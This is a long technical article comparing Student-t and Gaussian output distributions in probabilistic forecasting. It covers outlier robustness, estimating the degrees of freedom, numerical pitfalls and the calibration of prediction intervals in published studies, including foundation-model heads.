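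A Gaussian fit also makes outliers hard to find afterwards. The value 160 is only 2.23 fitted standard deviations from the fitted mean, so a rule that deletes values more than 3 standard deviations away would keep it. With six values, none can be more than √5 ≈ 2.24 fitted standard deviations from the mean.

Aravkin and colleagues show the opposite mistake in real data from tracking an object by sound as it hung about 200 metres below a ship. Large measurement errors distorted the first Gaussian fit so much that a 3-standard-deviation rule deleted good measurements along with the bad ones. The second fit, made without the deleted measurements, smoothed away real movement. The Student-t fit used all the data and kept more of that movement.

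### More than one minimum

The Gaussian loss is convex in μ, so it has a single minimum that optimization can reach from any starting point. The Student-t loss for each observation is convex in μ only when the observation lies within √ν scales of μ. Beyond that, the observation's pull on μ weakens with distance, and the total loss can have several minima.

The six values show how this can go wrong. Suppose ν = 4, the scale is held at 2, and the reweighting starts from 160 instead of 100. Then 160 has nearly all the weight, the other five values look like outliers, and the procedure settles at about 158.4. The loss there is far worse than at 100, but small steps can't escape this solution. Re-estimating the scale in each round fixes the problem in this case. The other five values fit so poorly that s rises to about 4 and then to about 8, which restores their weight, and the fit ends at 100.17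 as before. There is no assurance that a network with thousands of parameters will escape a poor solution in the same way, though its loss isn't convex with a Gaussian head either.

Aravkin and colleagues point out that every distribution whose tails decay more slowly than an exponential has a non-convex loss. This includes the Student-t, whose tails approach a power law, so a different formula with similarly heavy tails would have the same problem.

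The Laplace distribution, whose loss is the absolute error, is a compromise between the Gaussian and the Student-t. Its tails are heavier than a Gaussian's and its loss is convex, but an outlier's pull on the predicted center stays constant as the outlier moves farther away, whereas under a Student-t it eventually shrinks.

To avoid the poor minima, Barron describes starting training with a convex loss and gradually making it more robust. For a Student-t head, that would mean starting with a large ν and lowering it. This often works, though not always.

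### Outlier or new level

Any model that discounts large errors is slow to accept a real change of level, because the first outcome after the change looks like an outlier. A common way to track a level θ is to move it part of the way towards each new outcome. The Student-t version, which Lange, van Os and van Dijk (2025), in *Implicit score-driven filters for time-varying parameter models*, take as their starting point, is

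$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\frac{H\,(y-\theta)}{1+z^2/\nu}$$

where z = (y − θ)/s and H is the learning rate. As ν grows, the denominator tends to 1 and the level always moves by the fraction H of the gap, which is the Gaussian rule.

Suppose that the 1,500 MW smelter closes and every later reading matches the new level exactly. Suppose also that H = 0.3, and that ν = 4 and s = 212 MW as in the demand example. The Gaussian rule moves the level by 450 MW after the first reading and closes half the gap after two. The Student-t rule moves it by 33 MW after the first reading and needs 19 readings to close half the gap. It takes 29 readings to come within 150 MW of the new level, compared with 7 for the Gaussian rule. If the first reading were instead a single meter fault, the Student-t rule would do better, because it would wrongly move the level by 33 MW rather than 450 MW.

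A higher learning rate speeds up the response, but in the rule above an H greater than 1 can move the level past the outcome. Lange and colleagues avoid this by choosing the new level that maximises the log density of the outcome, minus a penalty for moving away from the old level. The new level is always between the old level and the outcome.

For an extreme outcome, the quantity they maximise can have two peaks, one near the outcome and one near the old level. As the outcome moves further away, the peak near the old level becomes the higher one. They applied their rule and the standard one to the spread between three-month and six-month US Treasury bill rates, using 249 quarterly values from 1959 to 2021. Their rule had an estimated H of about 24, so the level could follow an ordinary movement up to 96% of the way, yet an extreme value in the third quarter of 1982 barely affected it. Its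 in-sample squared error was about 18% lower than that of the standard rule, which had an H of 2.2 and zigzagged around the data after 2010. The filter still processes each outcome separately, so in the first quarter it could not have distinguished a lasting jump of the 1982 size from an outlier.

Telling a bad reading from a real change takes information from outside the series. Aravkin and colleagues simulated a sudden jump measured by two sensors. One reported frequently but was often badly wrong, and the other was accurate but reported only at every tenth step. Using a Student-t only for the bad sensor's noise removed the outliers but blurred the jump. Using a Student-t for everything, including the accurate sensor, also failed, because the model then treated readings taken during the jump as outliers. The model that worked used a Student-t for the bad sensor and for changes in the level,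 and a Gaussian for the accurate sensor. A grid operator could similarly treat meter readings as error-prone and a notice of the smelter's closure as reliable.

Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016), in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*, describe how methods that use squared error to find changes of level in a series often add false changes to fit outliers. They prove that only a bounded loss, one that stops growing beyond some error, withstands arbitrarily extreme outliers in this task. The Student-t loss keeps growing, although only logarithmically, so a sufficiently extreme value would still produce a false change.

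### Discounting an outlier and forecasting the next one

A forecasting model can't simply adopt a bounded loss, because the corresponding density would never fall below some positive value and the area under it would be infinite. The most robust losses in Barron's family have this problem, so they correspond to no probability distribution. They can give a good central estimate but not the probability of a large miss, and the forecaster would need another method for the tails.

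A Student-t has heavier tails than a Gaussian, but a Student-t fit that has discounted one outlier may still give another almost no probability. In the six-value example, the fitted Gaussian puts the chance of a value of 160 or more at about 1 in 78. The fitted Student-t puts it at about 1 in 36,000 because its scale is much smaller. The observed frequency was 1 in 6. If the 160 was a faulty reading, the Student-t forecast is much better. If about one evening in six does end near 160, the Student-t interval will miss those evenings, and its centre will be about 10 below the average outcome. The Gaussian mean of 110 would then be more useful to someone buying electricity to cover total demand, although the Gaussian interval stops at 153.9 and also misses the high evenings.

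These figures depend on holding ν at 4. A smaller ν discounts outliers more strongly and makes new ones more likely in the forecast, but *Robust Regression with Student's T* warns that a smaller ν can be inefficient when the data fit a larger one. According to *Robustness Properties of the Student t Based Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, a single outlier has a limited effect on the centre and the scale if the user fixes ν. If the fit also estimates ν, the effect on the centre is still limited, but the effects on ν and the scale are not. A large enough outlier lowers both, which makes the middle of the distribution narrower and its tails heavier.

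## Setting the degrees of freedom and the scale

When ν is estimated from the data, a single outlier can distort the scale. Some forecasters therefore fix ν, often between 3 and 5, and fit only the location and scale. Others estimate one ν for a whole dataset, as Bollerslev did for exchange rates and Berrisch and Ziel did for gas prices. Networks such as Lag-Llama predict a new ν for every forecast. Letting ν vary more freely can give a closer fit, but it requires far more data.

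### Which moments exist

The Student-t has power-law tails, so the average of |y|ᵏ is finite only if k is below ν. ν therefore determines which summary statistics, such as the mean and variance, a forecast can have.

| ν | Mean | Variance | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| above 1, up to 2 | exists | infinite | undefined |
| above 2, up to 4 | exists | finite | infinite |
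| above 4 | exists | finite | finite |

The Student-t distribution has a defined skewness only when ν is above 3, and that skewness is zero. PyTorch accepts any positive ν but returns NaN for the mean when ν is 1 or less. With ν = 1.5, the standard deviation of simulated outcomes depends mostly on the number of simulations.

### Keeping the parameters in range

The last layer of a network can produce any number, but s and ν must be positive, so a *positivity function* converts the raw output. The usual choices are the exponential, the softplus and the squareplus, (x + √(x² + 4))/2.

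| Raw output x | Exponential | Softplus | Squareplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 0.099 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 10.0 | 10.1 |

The exponential turns a modest change in the raw output into a large change in the scale. ngboost_lightning, a library for boosted decision trees, uses the exponential for the scale and holds ν fixed. The squareplus approaches zero slowly, so a scale of 0.001 needs a raw output near −1,000, compared with about −7 for the exponential or softplus. This makes it harder for the scale to collapse toward zero.

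Rounding can still make a scale zero or negative. In the bug report *softplus can return negative values* (2022), a user of GluonTS, an open-source forecasting library, got −0.0000019 for an input of −20. The exact value is about 0.000000002. Many libraries therefore set a minimum scale, which is 0.000001 by default in TorchUncertainty.

Some libraries also keep ν above 2. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, *time series utils* computes ν as 2 plus the squareplus of the raw output. A raw output of zero then gives ν = 3, and reaching ν = 30 takes a raw output of about 28. The bound guarantees a finite variance, but the variance can still be too large to be useful. At ν = 2.01, the standard deviation is 14 times the scale. The bound also excludes tails heavier than those at ν = 2. The raw day-ahead gas price changes, with ν = 2.26, came close to that limit, but the standardised errors,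 with ν above 6, did not.

### The scale is not the standard deviation

Code and papers often call the Student-t scale "sigma", so users can easily mistake it for the standard deviation. The TensorFlow documentation warns that the two differ. The documentation of the Python library ProbFlow describes the scale as the parameter that determines the standard deviation, but this is true only when ν is known. With ν = 3, a scale of 300 MW means a standard deviation of 520 MW.

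To give a Student-t a chosen standard deviation σ, the forecaster sets

$$s=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\nu-2}{\nu}}$$

The multiplier is 0.89 at ν = 10, 0.77 at ν = 5 and 0.58 at ν = 3. It then drops quickly, to 0.22 at ν = 2.1 and to zero at ν = 2. The formula is safe for moderate ν but breaks down near 2, because at ν = 2 no positive scale gives a finite standard deviation.

### Why ν is hard to estimate

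Hjort (2026), in *The exact amount of t-ness that the normal model can tolerate*, a paper dating from the 1990s, expands the log density for large ν. With z = (y − μ)/s,

$$\log f_\nu(y)\approx\log f_{\text{Gaussian}}(y)+\frac{1}{\nu}\left(\frac{z^4}{4}-\frac{z^2}{2}-\frac14\right)$$

The fit depends on 1/ν, which barely changes once ν is large. Doubling ν from 3 to 6 lowers 1/ν by 0.167, while doubling ν from 30 to 60 lowers it by 0.017. For fixed location and scale, the likelihood therefore levels off at a positive constant as ν grows, as *A simulation study to compare reference and other priors* notes.

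The bracket is −0.5 for an error of z = 1, 1.75 for z = 2 and 55.75 for z = 4. Near the Gaussian limit, one error of z = 4 therefore outweighs about 110 errors of z = 1, so the estimate depends mainly on a few large errors.

Summing the brackets over n errors, with the location and scale of the Gaussian fit, gives n(k − 3)/4, where k is the sample kurtosis. If k is below 3, the likelihood improves as ν grows towards infinity. With Gaussian data, this happens in about half of large samples. By Hjort's approximation, it also happens in about one in ten samples of 1,000 errors whose true ν is 30. Hasannasab and colleagues report that both they and earlier researchers saw the EM algorithm diverge in some experiments. Letting ν grow without limit does little harm, because the fit then approaches the Gaussian one.

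The table gives approximate standard errors for an estimated ν when the location and scale are also unknown, using the standard large-sample formula for independent errors. The two sample sizes are a year of daily errors and a year of hourly errors.

| True ν | 365 errors | 8,760 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 40 | 8 |

A year of hourly demand errors is easily enough to distinguish ν = 4 from ν = 8. Fitting a separate ν for each hour of the day leaves 365 errors per fit, which is too few to distinguish ν = 8 from ν = 12. Hourly errors are correlated, so the uncertainty in ν is larger than it would be for independent errors. A network that predicts ν for every forecast has only one outcome per forecast, so it can learn ν only by pooling forecasts with similar inputs.

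Estimating ν also makes the scale less certain. Under Hjort's formulas, the scale estimate near the Gaussian limit has a variance of about 7σ²/(6n) when ν is unknown, compared with σ²/(2n) when the Gaussian is assumed. A sample that makes the tails look too heavy also makes the scale look too small.

### When the extra parameter is worth estimating

Hjort worked out when a Gaussian fit is more precise than the correct three-parameter fit, even though the errors really follow a Student-t. The Gaussian fit is biased, but it has one fewer parameter to estimate. For quantiles, probabilities and standard deviations, the Gaussian fit has the smaller mean squared error when

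$$\nu\ge 1.458\sqrt{n}$$

Under the rule, ν must exceed about 28 for 365 errors and about 136 for 8,760. The rule also holds for linear regression. If the tails are only slightly heavier than Gaussian, the choice between Gaussian and Student-t makes no difference to the estimate of the centre in large samples.

The true ν is unknown, so Hjort also proposed weighted averages of the two estimates. One version computes T = √(1.5n)/ν̂, where ν̂ is the estimated ν, and gives the Student-t estimate the weight

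$$w=\frac{T^2\Phi(T)+T\varphi(T)}{(T^2+1)\Phi(T)+T\varphi(T)}$$

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of a standard Gaussian. With 365 errors and ν̂ = 20, T is 1.17 and w is 0.62. A 99% quantile would then be 62% of the way from the Gaussian estimate to the Student-t one. Such averages did almost as well as the full Student-t fit when tails were clearly heavy, and considerably better when they were close to Gaussian.

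A Bayesian analysis can stabilize the estimate with a prior, a distribution for ν chosen before seeing the data. A uniform prior over all positive values does not work, because the likelihood does not fall to zero as ν grows, so the resulting distribution for ν has infinite total area. A contributor to *Do we have any recommendations for priors for student_t's degrees of freedom* (2015), a discussion on a statistics blog, recommends a gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 0.1. It peaks at ν = 10 and puts 90% of its probability between about 3.6 and 47. With 365 errors and a true ν of 30, this prior would strongly influence the estimate, which is reasonable because the data provide little information about ν.

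### Repeated values and unbounded likelihood

The Student-t likelihood also has a fault that more data do not cure. Suppose k of n values are identical. Put the centre exactly on them and shrink the scale. The density at each identical value grows in proportion to 1/s, while the density at each of the other values falls in proportion to s^ν. The likelihood as a whole is then proportional to

$$s^{(n-k)\nu-k}$$

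which grows without limit as s approaches zero whenever ν is below k/(n − k). Even a single value, with k = 1, is enough if ν may be as small as 1/n. Fernández and Steel, in *Multivariate Student-t Regression Models*, therefore called global maximisation of the likelihood "a vacuous exercise". In practice, fitting routines look for a local maximum at a sensible ν, and a lower bound on ν keeps them away from the fault unless many values repeat.

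*On the Dangers of Modelling Through Continuous Distributions* (1998) examines 49 returns from 1991 on shares in Abbey National, a British bank. The price was recorded in whole pence, and seven of the returns were exactly zero. With a prior that allowed ν to be arbitrarily close to zero, Bayesian inference was impossible because the total area under the posterior was infinite. The paper solves this by treating each recorded price as an interval of one penny. The model then assigns the interval a probability, which can't exceed 1.

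They compared this with adding a tiny random amount to each price so that no two returns were equal. With ν free, the two methods gave similar results. When they fixed ν at a very small value, the fit to the perturbed data gave almost all the weight to the seven near-zero returns and very little to the other 42.

With a lower bound of 2 on ν, the likelihood is unbounded only if more than two-thirds of the values are identical. Fixing ν at 3 raises that share to three-quarters, but slow-moving products can have no sales on more than three-quarters of days. A network can have an unbounded likelihood with fewer repeated values because its scale depends on the inputs. If it learns that solar output is exactly zero at night, it can shrink the scale for night hours alone, whether the output distribution is Gaussian or Student-t. The score for those hours then depends on the floor on the scale.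 With ν = 3 and a floor of 0.000001, a perfect night forecast has a log score of −12.8, and lowering the floor to 0.0000000001 makes it −22.0. A comparison of average log scores could therefore depend mainly on the floors that two libraries use. Removing the night hours or giving them a separate probability of exactly zero avoids this.

### Fixing ν at 3

Fixing ν avoids most of these difficulties. *Parameter Efficient Deep Probabilistic Forecasting* (Sprangers, Schelter and de Rijke, 2021) introduced BiTCN, which combines one convolutional network that reads the past with another that reads known future inputs, such as holidays. Its head outputs a location and a scale, with ν fixed at 3. The printed loss omits the term that penalises a large scale. Training without that term would widen every forecast indefinitely, so the omission is presumably a slip in the paper rather than in the code.

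To test the choice, Sprangers and colleagues retrained BiTCN with a Gaussian head on hourly electricity use by 370 customers and hourly occupancy of 963 Californian freeway lanes. They describe the Gaussian results as 5–15% different, but their table shows larger gaps. The table below averages the results over five training runs. Lower is better, and the quantile loss is averaged over nine quantiles.

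| Dataset and measure | Gaussian | Student-t, ν = 3 | Gaussian worse by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, percentage error (sMAPE) | 0.117 | 0.089 | 31% |
| Electricity, squared error (NRMSE) | 0.713 | 0.648 | 10% |
| Electricity, quantile loss | 0.062 | 0.052 | 19% |
| Traffic, percentage error (sMAPE) | 0.175 | 0.127 | 38% |
| Traffic, squared error (NRMSE) | 0.404 | 0.372 | 9% |
| Traffic, quantile loss | 0.115 | 0.091 | 26% |

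The quantile-loss gaps are far larger than the variation between training runs, but the squared-error gap on the traffic data is not. Part of the Student-t's advantage is easier training. The Gaussian version needed gradient clipping, a cap on the size of the gradient, because the gradient for a Gaussian's width grows with the square of the error. Sprangers and colleagues also selected its training settings using the Student-t loss, which may have hurt its results. They attribute the larger gaps on the traffic data to values bunched near zero, but a Student-t is symmetric and doesn't represent that either. The experiment is better evidence that ν = 3 works as a training loss than that it describes the errors accurately.

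### Fixing ν at 5 in a Bayesian neural network

*Rethinking Likelihood distributions*, from July 2026, tests a fixed ν against known noise. In a Bayesian neural network, each weight has a distribution instead of a single value. The network makes each forecast several times with newly drawn weights, and the study uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of those outputs to set the likelihood. The Student-t has the scale

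$$s=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\nu-2}{\nu}}+0.00001$$

where the small constant prevents numerical errors. To choose ν, the researchers trained networks on 3,000 examples with Gaussian noise, using 30 random starts for each value.

| ν | CRPS | Squared error | Training epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.54 | 424 | 19 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 1.02 | 106 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 1.02 | 106 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 107 |
| 15 | 0.14 | 1.01 | 109 |

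They chose ν = 5 partly because of the large gap in CRPS between ν = 2 and ν = 5, which follows from the scale formula. At ν = 2 the square root is zero, so the scale is 0.00001 for every forecast, whatever σ is. With the data rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, a miss of 0.01 is 1,000 times the scale. The network can't widen the distribution, and the outcomes it already fits best have the most influence on the centre. The CRPS of 4.54 at ν = 2 is not evidence about heavy tails, because a Student-t with ν = 2 and a scale of ordinary size would not have this problem. The rows for ν = 5 and ν = 7 are identical, including their standard deviations, which may be a copying error. The experiment does show that, on Gaussian noise, values of ν from 5 to 15 made no visible difference.

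The main experiment used the curve y = x³ plus noise with a standard deviation of 3. The noise was Gaussian, skewed (gamma) or Student-t with ν = 5. The researchers trained four network shapes with three likelihoods (Gaussian, skew-normal and Student-t) on 300, 3,000 and 30,000 examples. The table shows how many of the four networks had a significantly better CRPS with each likelihood than with the other two, and this number was always zero for the skew-normal.

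| Noise | 300 examples | 3,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Gaussian 3, no winner 1 | Student-t 3, no winner 1 | Student-t 1, no winner 3 |
| Gamma | Gaussian 1, no winner 3 | Student-t 3, no winner 1 | Student-t 2, no winner 2 |
| Student-t | Gaussian 1, no winner 3 | Student-t 4 | Student-t 2, no winner 2 |

The paper concludes that the Student-t is a good default even when the noise is not heavy-tailed, except in small samples that are close to Gaussian. Its detailed results weaken that conclusion. The deepest network, with eight layers of four units, failed to learn the curve on the two larger datasets. Its squared errors there were about 130 to 164 under all three likelihoods, compared with about 1 for networks that learned the curve. This network accounts for the three Student-t wins with 30,000 examples that are otherwise hardest to explain, and for three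 of the ten with 3,000. On Gaussian noise with 3,000 examples, its CRPS was 1.77 with the Student-t and 1.78 with the Gaussian, but neither model had learned the curve. Without this network, the Student-t wins only two of nine comparisons at 30,000.

Some of the other gains also seem to come from easier training. With 3,000 examples and Gaussian noise, the network with four layers of eight units had an average squared error of 133 under the Gaussian likelihood and 11 under the Student-t. The Gaussian runs mostly failed to learn the curve, and that failure has little to do with the shape of the noise.

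The researchers then used a harder problem with 20 inputs, five outputs and five kinds of noise. The Student-t again won most CRPS comparisons. As theory would predict, the Gaussian did best with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 15 and 50,000 examples, where it won for three of four networks. With lognormal noise, which has a long right tail, the Gaussian had the lower squared error in all eight comparisons at 10,000 examples, although the Student-t usually had the better CRPS. The researchers attribute the Student-t's higher squared error to outliers pulling its centre towards the tail. The weights in a Student-t fit suggest the reverse, because they give less weight to the long tail and leave the centre below the mean, which is the value that minimises squared error.

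### A Student-t on log data has no mean

Forecasters often model the logarithm of sales, prices or demand, because it keeps forecasts positive and turns percentage changes into differences. If X = log Y follows a Student-t, then the mean of Y is

$$E[Y]=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}e^{x}f(x)\,dx$$

If log Y has a Student-t distribution, the mean of Y is infinite for every finite ν, so keeping ν above 2 or even setting it to 50 doesn't help. The mean is the integral of eˣ times the density of log Y at x. For large x, that density falls only as x^−(ν+1), while eˣ grows faster than any power of x. If log Y is Gaussian instead, the density falls faster than eˣ grows, and the mean of Y is exp(μ + σ²/2).

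This can go unnoticed in simulation, even with many simulated values. Suppose a shop's log sales follow a Student-t with ν = 4 and a scale of 0.2, and its median sales are 100 units. The average of a million simulated values is typically about 105, and the largest value, around 400,000 units, adds only 0.4 to that average. With 100 million simulated values, the largest is around 27 trillion units and adds about 270,000 to the average.

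Sprangers and colleagues trained BiTCN with a Student-t output and ν = 3 on log sales from the Favorita grocery dataset, so every forecast implies infinite mean sales. The quantiles remain valid, because exponentiating a quantile of log sales gives the same quantile of sales, so a shop that stocks to the 90% quantile would be unaffected. But if a shop orders the average of simulated sales, a single extreme draw could make the order absurdly large. Capping simulated values at a physical limit, such as the number of customers, makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends on the cap.

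The CRPS of such a forecast on the original scale is also infinite, whatever the outcome. The forecast probability of exceeding y falls only as a power of log y, so the squared difference that the CRPS integrates shrinks too slowly for the integral to be finite. A CRPS estimated from a few hundred simulated values will look ordinary, so it won't reveal the problem any more than the average does. Scoring the forecasts on the log scale, where the mean exists for ν above 1, avoids the problem.

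## What each distribution does to prediction intervals

Training can only choose a distribution from the model's output family, so if errors are heavy-tailed and the family is Gaussian, it finds the best-fitting Gaussian. The resulting prediction intervals are wrong in a pattern that a forecaster can calculate in advance. A Student-t with a badly chosen ν also gives wrong intervals, but in a different pattern.

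### Where a Gaussian fit ends up

Suppose the true distribution of an outcome has mean m and variance V, and any shape at all. As data accumulate, the average log score of a Gaussian forecast approaches

$$\log\sigma+\frac{V+(m-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{constant}$$

For any σ, the expected Gaussian negative log-likelihood is smallest when μ equals the true mean m. Its derivative with respect to σ is then 1/σ − V/σ³, where V is the true variance, and this is zero when σ² = V. The fit therefore recovers the true mean and variance even though the distribution is not Gaussian, and a flexible enough network does the same for every input. This requires a finite variance, so it fails for Student-t errors with ν ≤ 2.

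The same reasoning covers any family. If the true density is p and the forecast density is f, the expected log score exceeds the lowest achievable value by

$$D=\int p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{f(y)}\,dy$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when f matches p. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Huber with the first result on maximum likelihood under a wrong model, in 1967, and Akaike with showing five years later that the fit converges to the member of the assumed family with the smallest divergence. *Mean Square Error bounds for parameter estimation under model misspecification* (2015) applies this to the case where the model is Gaussian but the true distribution is not. *Asymptotic analysis of covariance parameter estimation for Gaussian processes* (2014) notes that the divergence in the standard result does not depend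 on the sample size.

More data improve the estimates of μ and σ but do not change D. For errors that follow a Student-t with ν = 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the true distribution has an expected log score of 1.372 and the best Gaussian has 1.419, so D is 0.047. The standard error of the fitted σ falls from about 7% with 365 independent errors to 1.5% with 8,760, while D stays at 0.047.

### Gaussian intervals when the errors have heavy tails

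In the demand example, let the errors follow a Student-t with ν = 5 and a standard deviation of 300 MW. The scale is 300 × √(3/5) ≈ 232 MW. A well-trained Gaussian has σ = 300 MW, so its 95% interval is ± 588 MW, or 2.53 times the Student-t scale. A Student-t with ν = 5 falls within 2.53 scales of its centre 94.7% of the time. The same steps at other levels give this table:

| Nominal level | Gaussian interval | Correct interval | Actual coverage of the Gaussian interval |
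|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ± 202 MW | ± 169 MW | 57.6% |
| 80% | ± 384 MW | ± 343 MW | 84.1% |
| 90% | ± 493 MW | ± 468 MW | 91.3% |
| 95% | ± 588 MW | ± 597 MW | 94.7% |
| 99% | ± 773 MW | ± 937 MW | 97.9% |
| 99.9% | ± 987 MW | ± 1,596 MW | 99.2% |

A few very large errors account for much of the variance, and the Gaussian can allow for them only by widening every interval. Its intervals are therefore too wide for most forecasts but still far too narrow to cover the largest errors. At the 99.9% level, a year of hourly forecasts should have about 9 misses but would have about 71 with the Gaussian.

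When errors follow a Student-t distribution with ν = 5, the Gaussian's intervals are too wide at low levels and too narrow at high ones. Their coverage is correct at a level of about 94%, very close to the 95% that people most often check. The Gaussian's 95% interval would cover 95.7% of outcomes if ν were 3, 95.0% if it were 4 and 94.7% if it were 10. Good coverage at 95% is therefore almost no evidence that errors are Gaussian. With ν = 5, it would take about 30,000 independent forecasts for the coverage error to reach two standard errors at the 95% level, but only about 170 at the 50% level and 330 at the 99% level.

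RiskMetrics, J. P. Morgan's method for measuring market risk, forecasts each day's variance as a weighted average of past squared returns, with the weights shrinking by 6% a day, and assumes Gaussian errors. Its main output is value at risk, the loss that should be exceeded on only 5% of days, which it sets at 1.65 forecast standard deviations. Pafka and Kondor (2001), in *Evaluating the RiskMetrics Methodology in Measuring Volatility and Value-at-Risk in Financial Markets*, asked why such a simple method kept passing its tests. For a Student-t with ν = 7, the 5% quantile is −1.60 standard deviations, close to the Gaussian's −1.65, but the 1% quantile is −2.54, compared with −2.33 for the Gaussian.

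Pafka and Kondor then checked the 30 stocks of the Dow Jones index from August 1996 to August 2000, about 1,000 days for each. Returns fell below the 5% limit on 4.7% of days (± 0.6) and below the 1% limit on 1.4% of days (± 0.3). These limits are one-sided, so the 5% limit is the lower end of a central 90% interval. Pafka and Kondor attribute the method's good record mainly to the choice of the 95% level, but the capital rules of the time required 99%.

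The cancellation can fail, depending on the shape of the tails. For the Budapest stock index, Pafka and Kondor cite a fitted heavy-tailed distribution whose 5% quantile is 1.76 standard deviations from the centre and whose 1% quantile is 3.75. A Gaussian limit would be too close to the centre at both levels, though only slightly at 5%.

### Student-t intervals when the errors are Gaussian

The opposite mistake is to use a heavy-tailed Student-t when the errors really are Gaussian. Suppose that a head has ν fixed at 3, as in BiTCN, and training fits only the centre and the scale. The centre will be right. At the best scale, the pushes on the width from all the errors cancel, which for ν = 3 means that

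$$E\!\left[\frac{4z^2}{3+z^2}\right]=1,\qquad z=\frac{y-\mu}{s}$$

Solving this numerically for Gaussian errors gives s = 0.794σ, so the scale is 238 MW when σ = 300 MW. The 97.5% quantile of a standard Student-t with ν = 3 is 3.18, so the 95% interval is ±758 MW, 29% wider than the correct ±588 MW.

| Nominal level | Student-t interval, ν = 3 | Correct interval | Actual coverage of the Student-t interval |
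|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ± 182 MW | ± 202 MW | 45.6% |
| 80% | ± 390 MW | ± 384 MW | 80.6% |
| 90% | ± 560 MW | ± 493 MW | 93.8% |
| 95% | ± 758 MW | ± 588 MW | 98.8% |
| 99% | ± 1,390 MW | ± 773 MW | over 99.99% |

This time the intervals are too narrow at low coverage levels and too wide at high ones, and the errors cancel near 80%. A forecaster who checked only the 80% interval would find nothing wrong. A PIT histogram would reveal either error because it covers all levels at once.

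The two mistakes are about equally bad by the log score, but their practical effects are very different. The Student-t here has an expected log score about 0.04 above the Gaussian's, close to the 0.047 that the Gaussian loses when ν is really 5. A grid operator who holds reserves up to the top of the 99% interval would hold 164 MW too little with the Gaussian when ν is 5, and 617 MW too much with the Student-t here. The fitted Student-t also implies a standard deviation of s√3, or 412 MW, when the true value is 300 MW.

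If ν is free, training can correct the Student-t's intervals by raising it, but a Gaussian has no parameter that could correct its own.

### Four heads on five foundation models

A time-series foundation model is a large network trained on many series from different fields so that it can forecast new series without further training. In *Beyond Accuracy* (October 2025), Adler, Chang and colleagues measured the calibration of five of these models: Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong. They compared them with ARIMA and with N-BEATS, a neural network they trained separately on each dataset. Every model forecast 64 steps ahead.

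The first of their three measures, the *probabilistic calibration error* (PCE), takes the nine quantiles from 10% to 90% and compares each with the share of outcomes that fell below it:

$$\text{PCE}=\frac{1}{9}\sum_{q}\left|\,q-\text{share of outcomes below the forecast }q\text{-quantile}\right|$$

It is 0 for perfect calibration and at most 0.5. The *centred calibration error* (CCE) shows the direction of the error. It uses the central intervals at four levels c, namely 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%:

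$$\text{CCE}=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{c}\left(c-\text{share of outcomes inside the central }c\text{ interval}\right)$$

A positive CCE means the intervals contained too few outcomes, so the model was overconfident, and a negative CCE means it was underconfident. The third measure, *scaled interval width*, divides the width of each forecast interval by the distance between the same two quantiles of the actual outcomes. It measures sharpness, which the other two do not.

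All five models normally forecast quantiles directly, without a distribution family. With these original heads, they were much better calibrated than the two comparison models on five of the six datasets:

| Dataset | Series | PCE, foundation models | PCE, N-BEATS | PCE, ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online reviews, hourly | 239 | 0.012–0.015 | 0.061 | 0.176 |
| Shop sales, daily | 70 | 0.031–0.052 | 0.108 | 0.131 |
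| Blood glucose, every 5 minutes | 16 | 0.031–0.050 | 0.092 | 0.141 |
| Heart rate, every second | 6 | 0.048–0.077 | 0.121 | 0.204 |
| New York crime reports, daily | 5 | 0.014–0.035 | 0.103 | 0.168 |
| US patent filings, monthly | 83 | 0.154–0.259 | 0.242 | 0.247 |

The foundation models were not consistently overconfident or underconfident, except on the patent data, where they were all overconfident. Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM and Moirai 2.0 became overconfident when they had to use their own forecasts as input to reach 256 steps ahead.

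ARIMA was under-confident on the first five datasets, probably because its intervals had the wrong width, which may be a software problem. In a control experiment on pure Gaussian noise, where a Gaussian forecast has exactly the right shape, ARIMA's intervals were still about twice as wide as they should have been. Its CCE was −0.244, close to the −0.248 calculated for a perfect Gaussian forecast with its width doubled. ARIMA's under-confidence in this study is therefore weak evidence about the Gaussian shape.

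The experiment on heads is better evidence. Adler and colleagues froze the body of each foundation model and trained new heads on its internal values, using a large mixed dataset separate from the six test datasets. The four heads predicted a set of quantiles, a Gaussian, a Student-t, and a mixture of Gaussian, Student-t, log-normal and Laplace distributions. The retrained quantile head forecast as well as the original, so the training procedure seems sound.

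The Gaussian heads were consistently under-confident, with a lower CCE than the other heads and usually a higher PCE as a result. The quantile, Student-t and mixture heads had very similar calibration errors on every dataset. The choice of head barely affected the accuracy of the central forecast, although the Gaussian was occasionally slightly worse. In a further test, mixtures of five Gaussians and of five Student-t distributions were both about as well calibrated as the other non-Gaussian heads. The poor calibration therefore comes from using a single Gaussian, since a mixture of several can have heavier tails.

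The earlier calculation predicts that a Gaussian fitted to heavy-tailed errors will be under-confident. With ν = 5, its 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals would cover 24.3%, 47.2%, 67.3% and 84.1% of outcomes, which gives a CCE of −0.057 and a PCE of 0.025. That PCE would count as good calibration by the study's rough standard of 0.05, so the CCE is more informative here.

The study tested no quantiles below 10% or above 90%, so its widest interval was 80%. When errors have heavy tails, a Gaussian's intervals are too wide at every level up to 80% and become too narrow only above about 94%. The finding that Gaussian heads are under-confident therefore does not extend to their 99% intervals, which may well have been too narrow. The other three heads were similar within the tested range but may differ outside it. On Gaussian errors, for example, a Student-t with ν = 3 would have an almost perfect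 80% interval but a 99% interval that is 80% too wide. Adler and colleagues also report a "tail" version of their measures, but it uses the same 10% and 90% quantiles. They suggest testing quantiles such as 0.1% and 99.9% in future.

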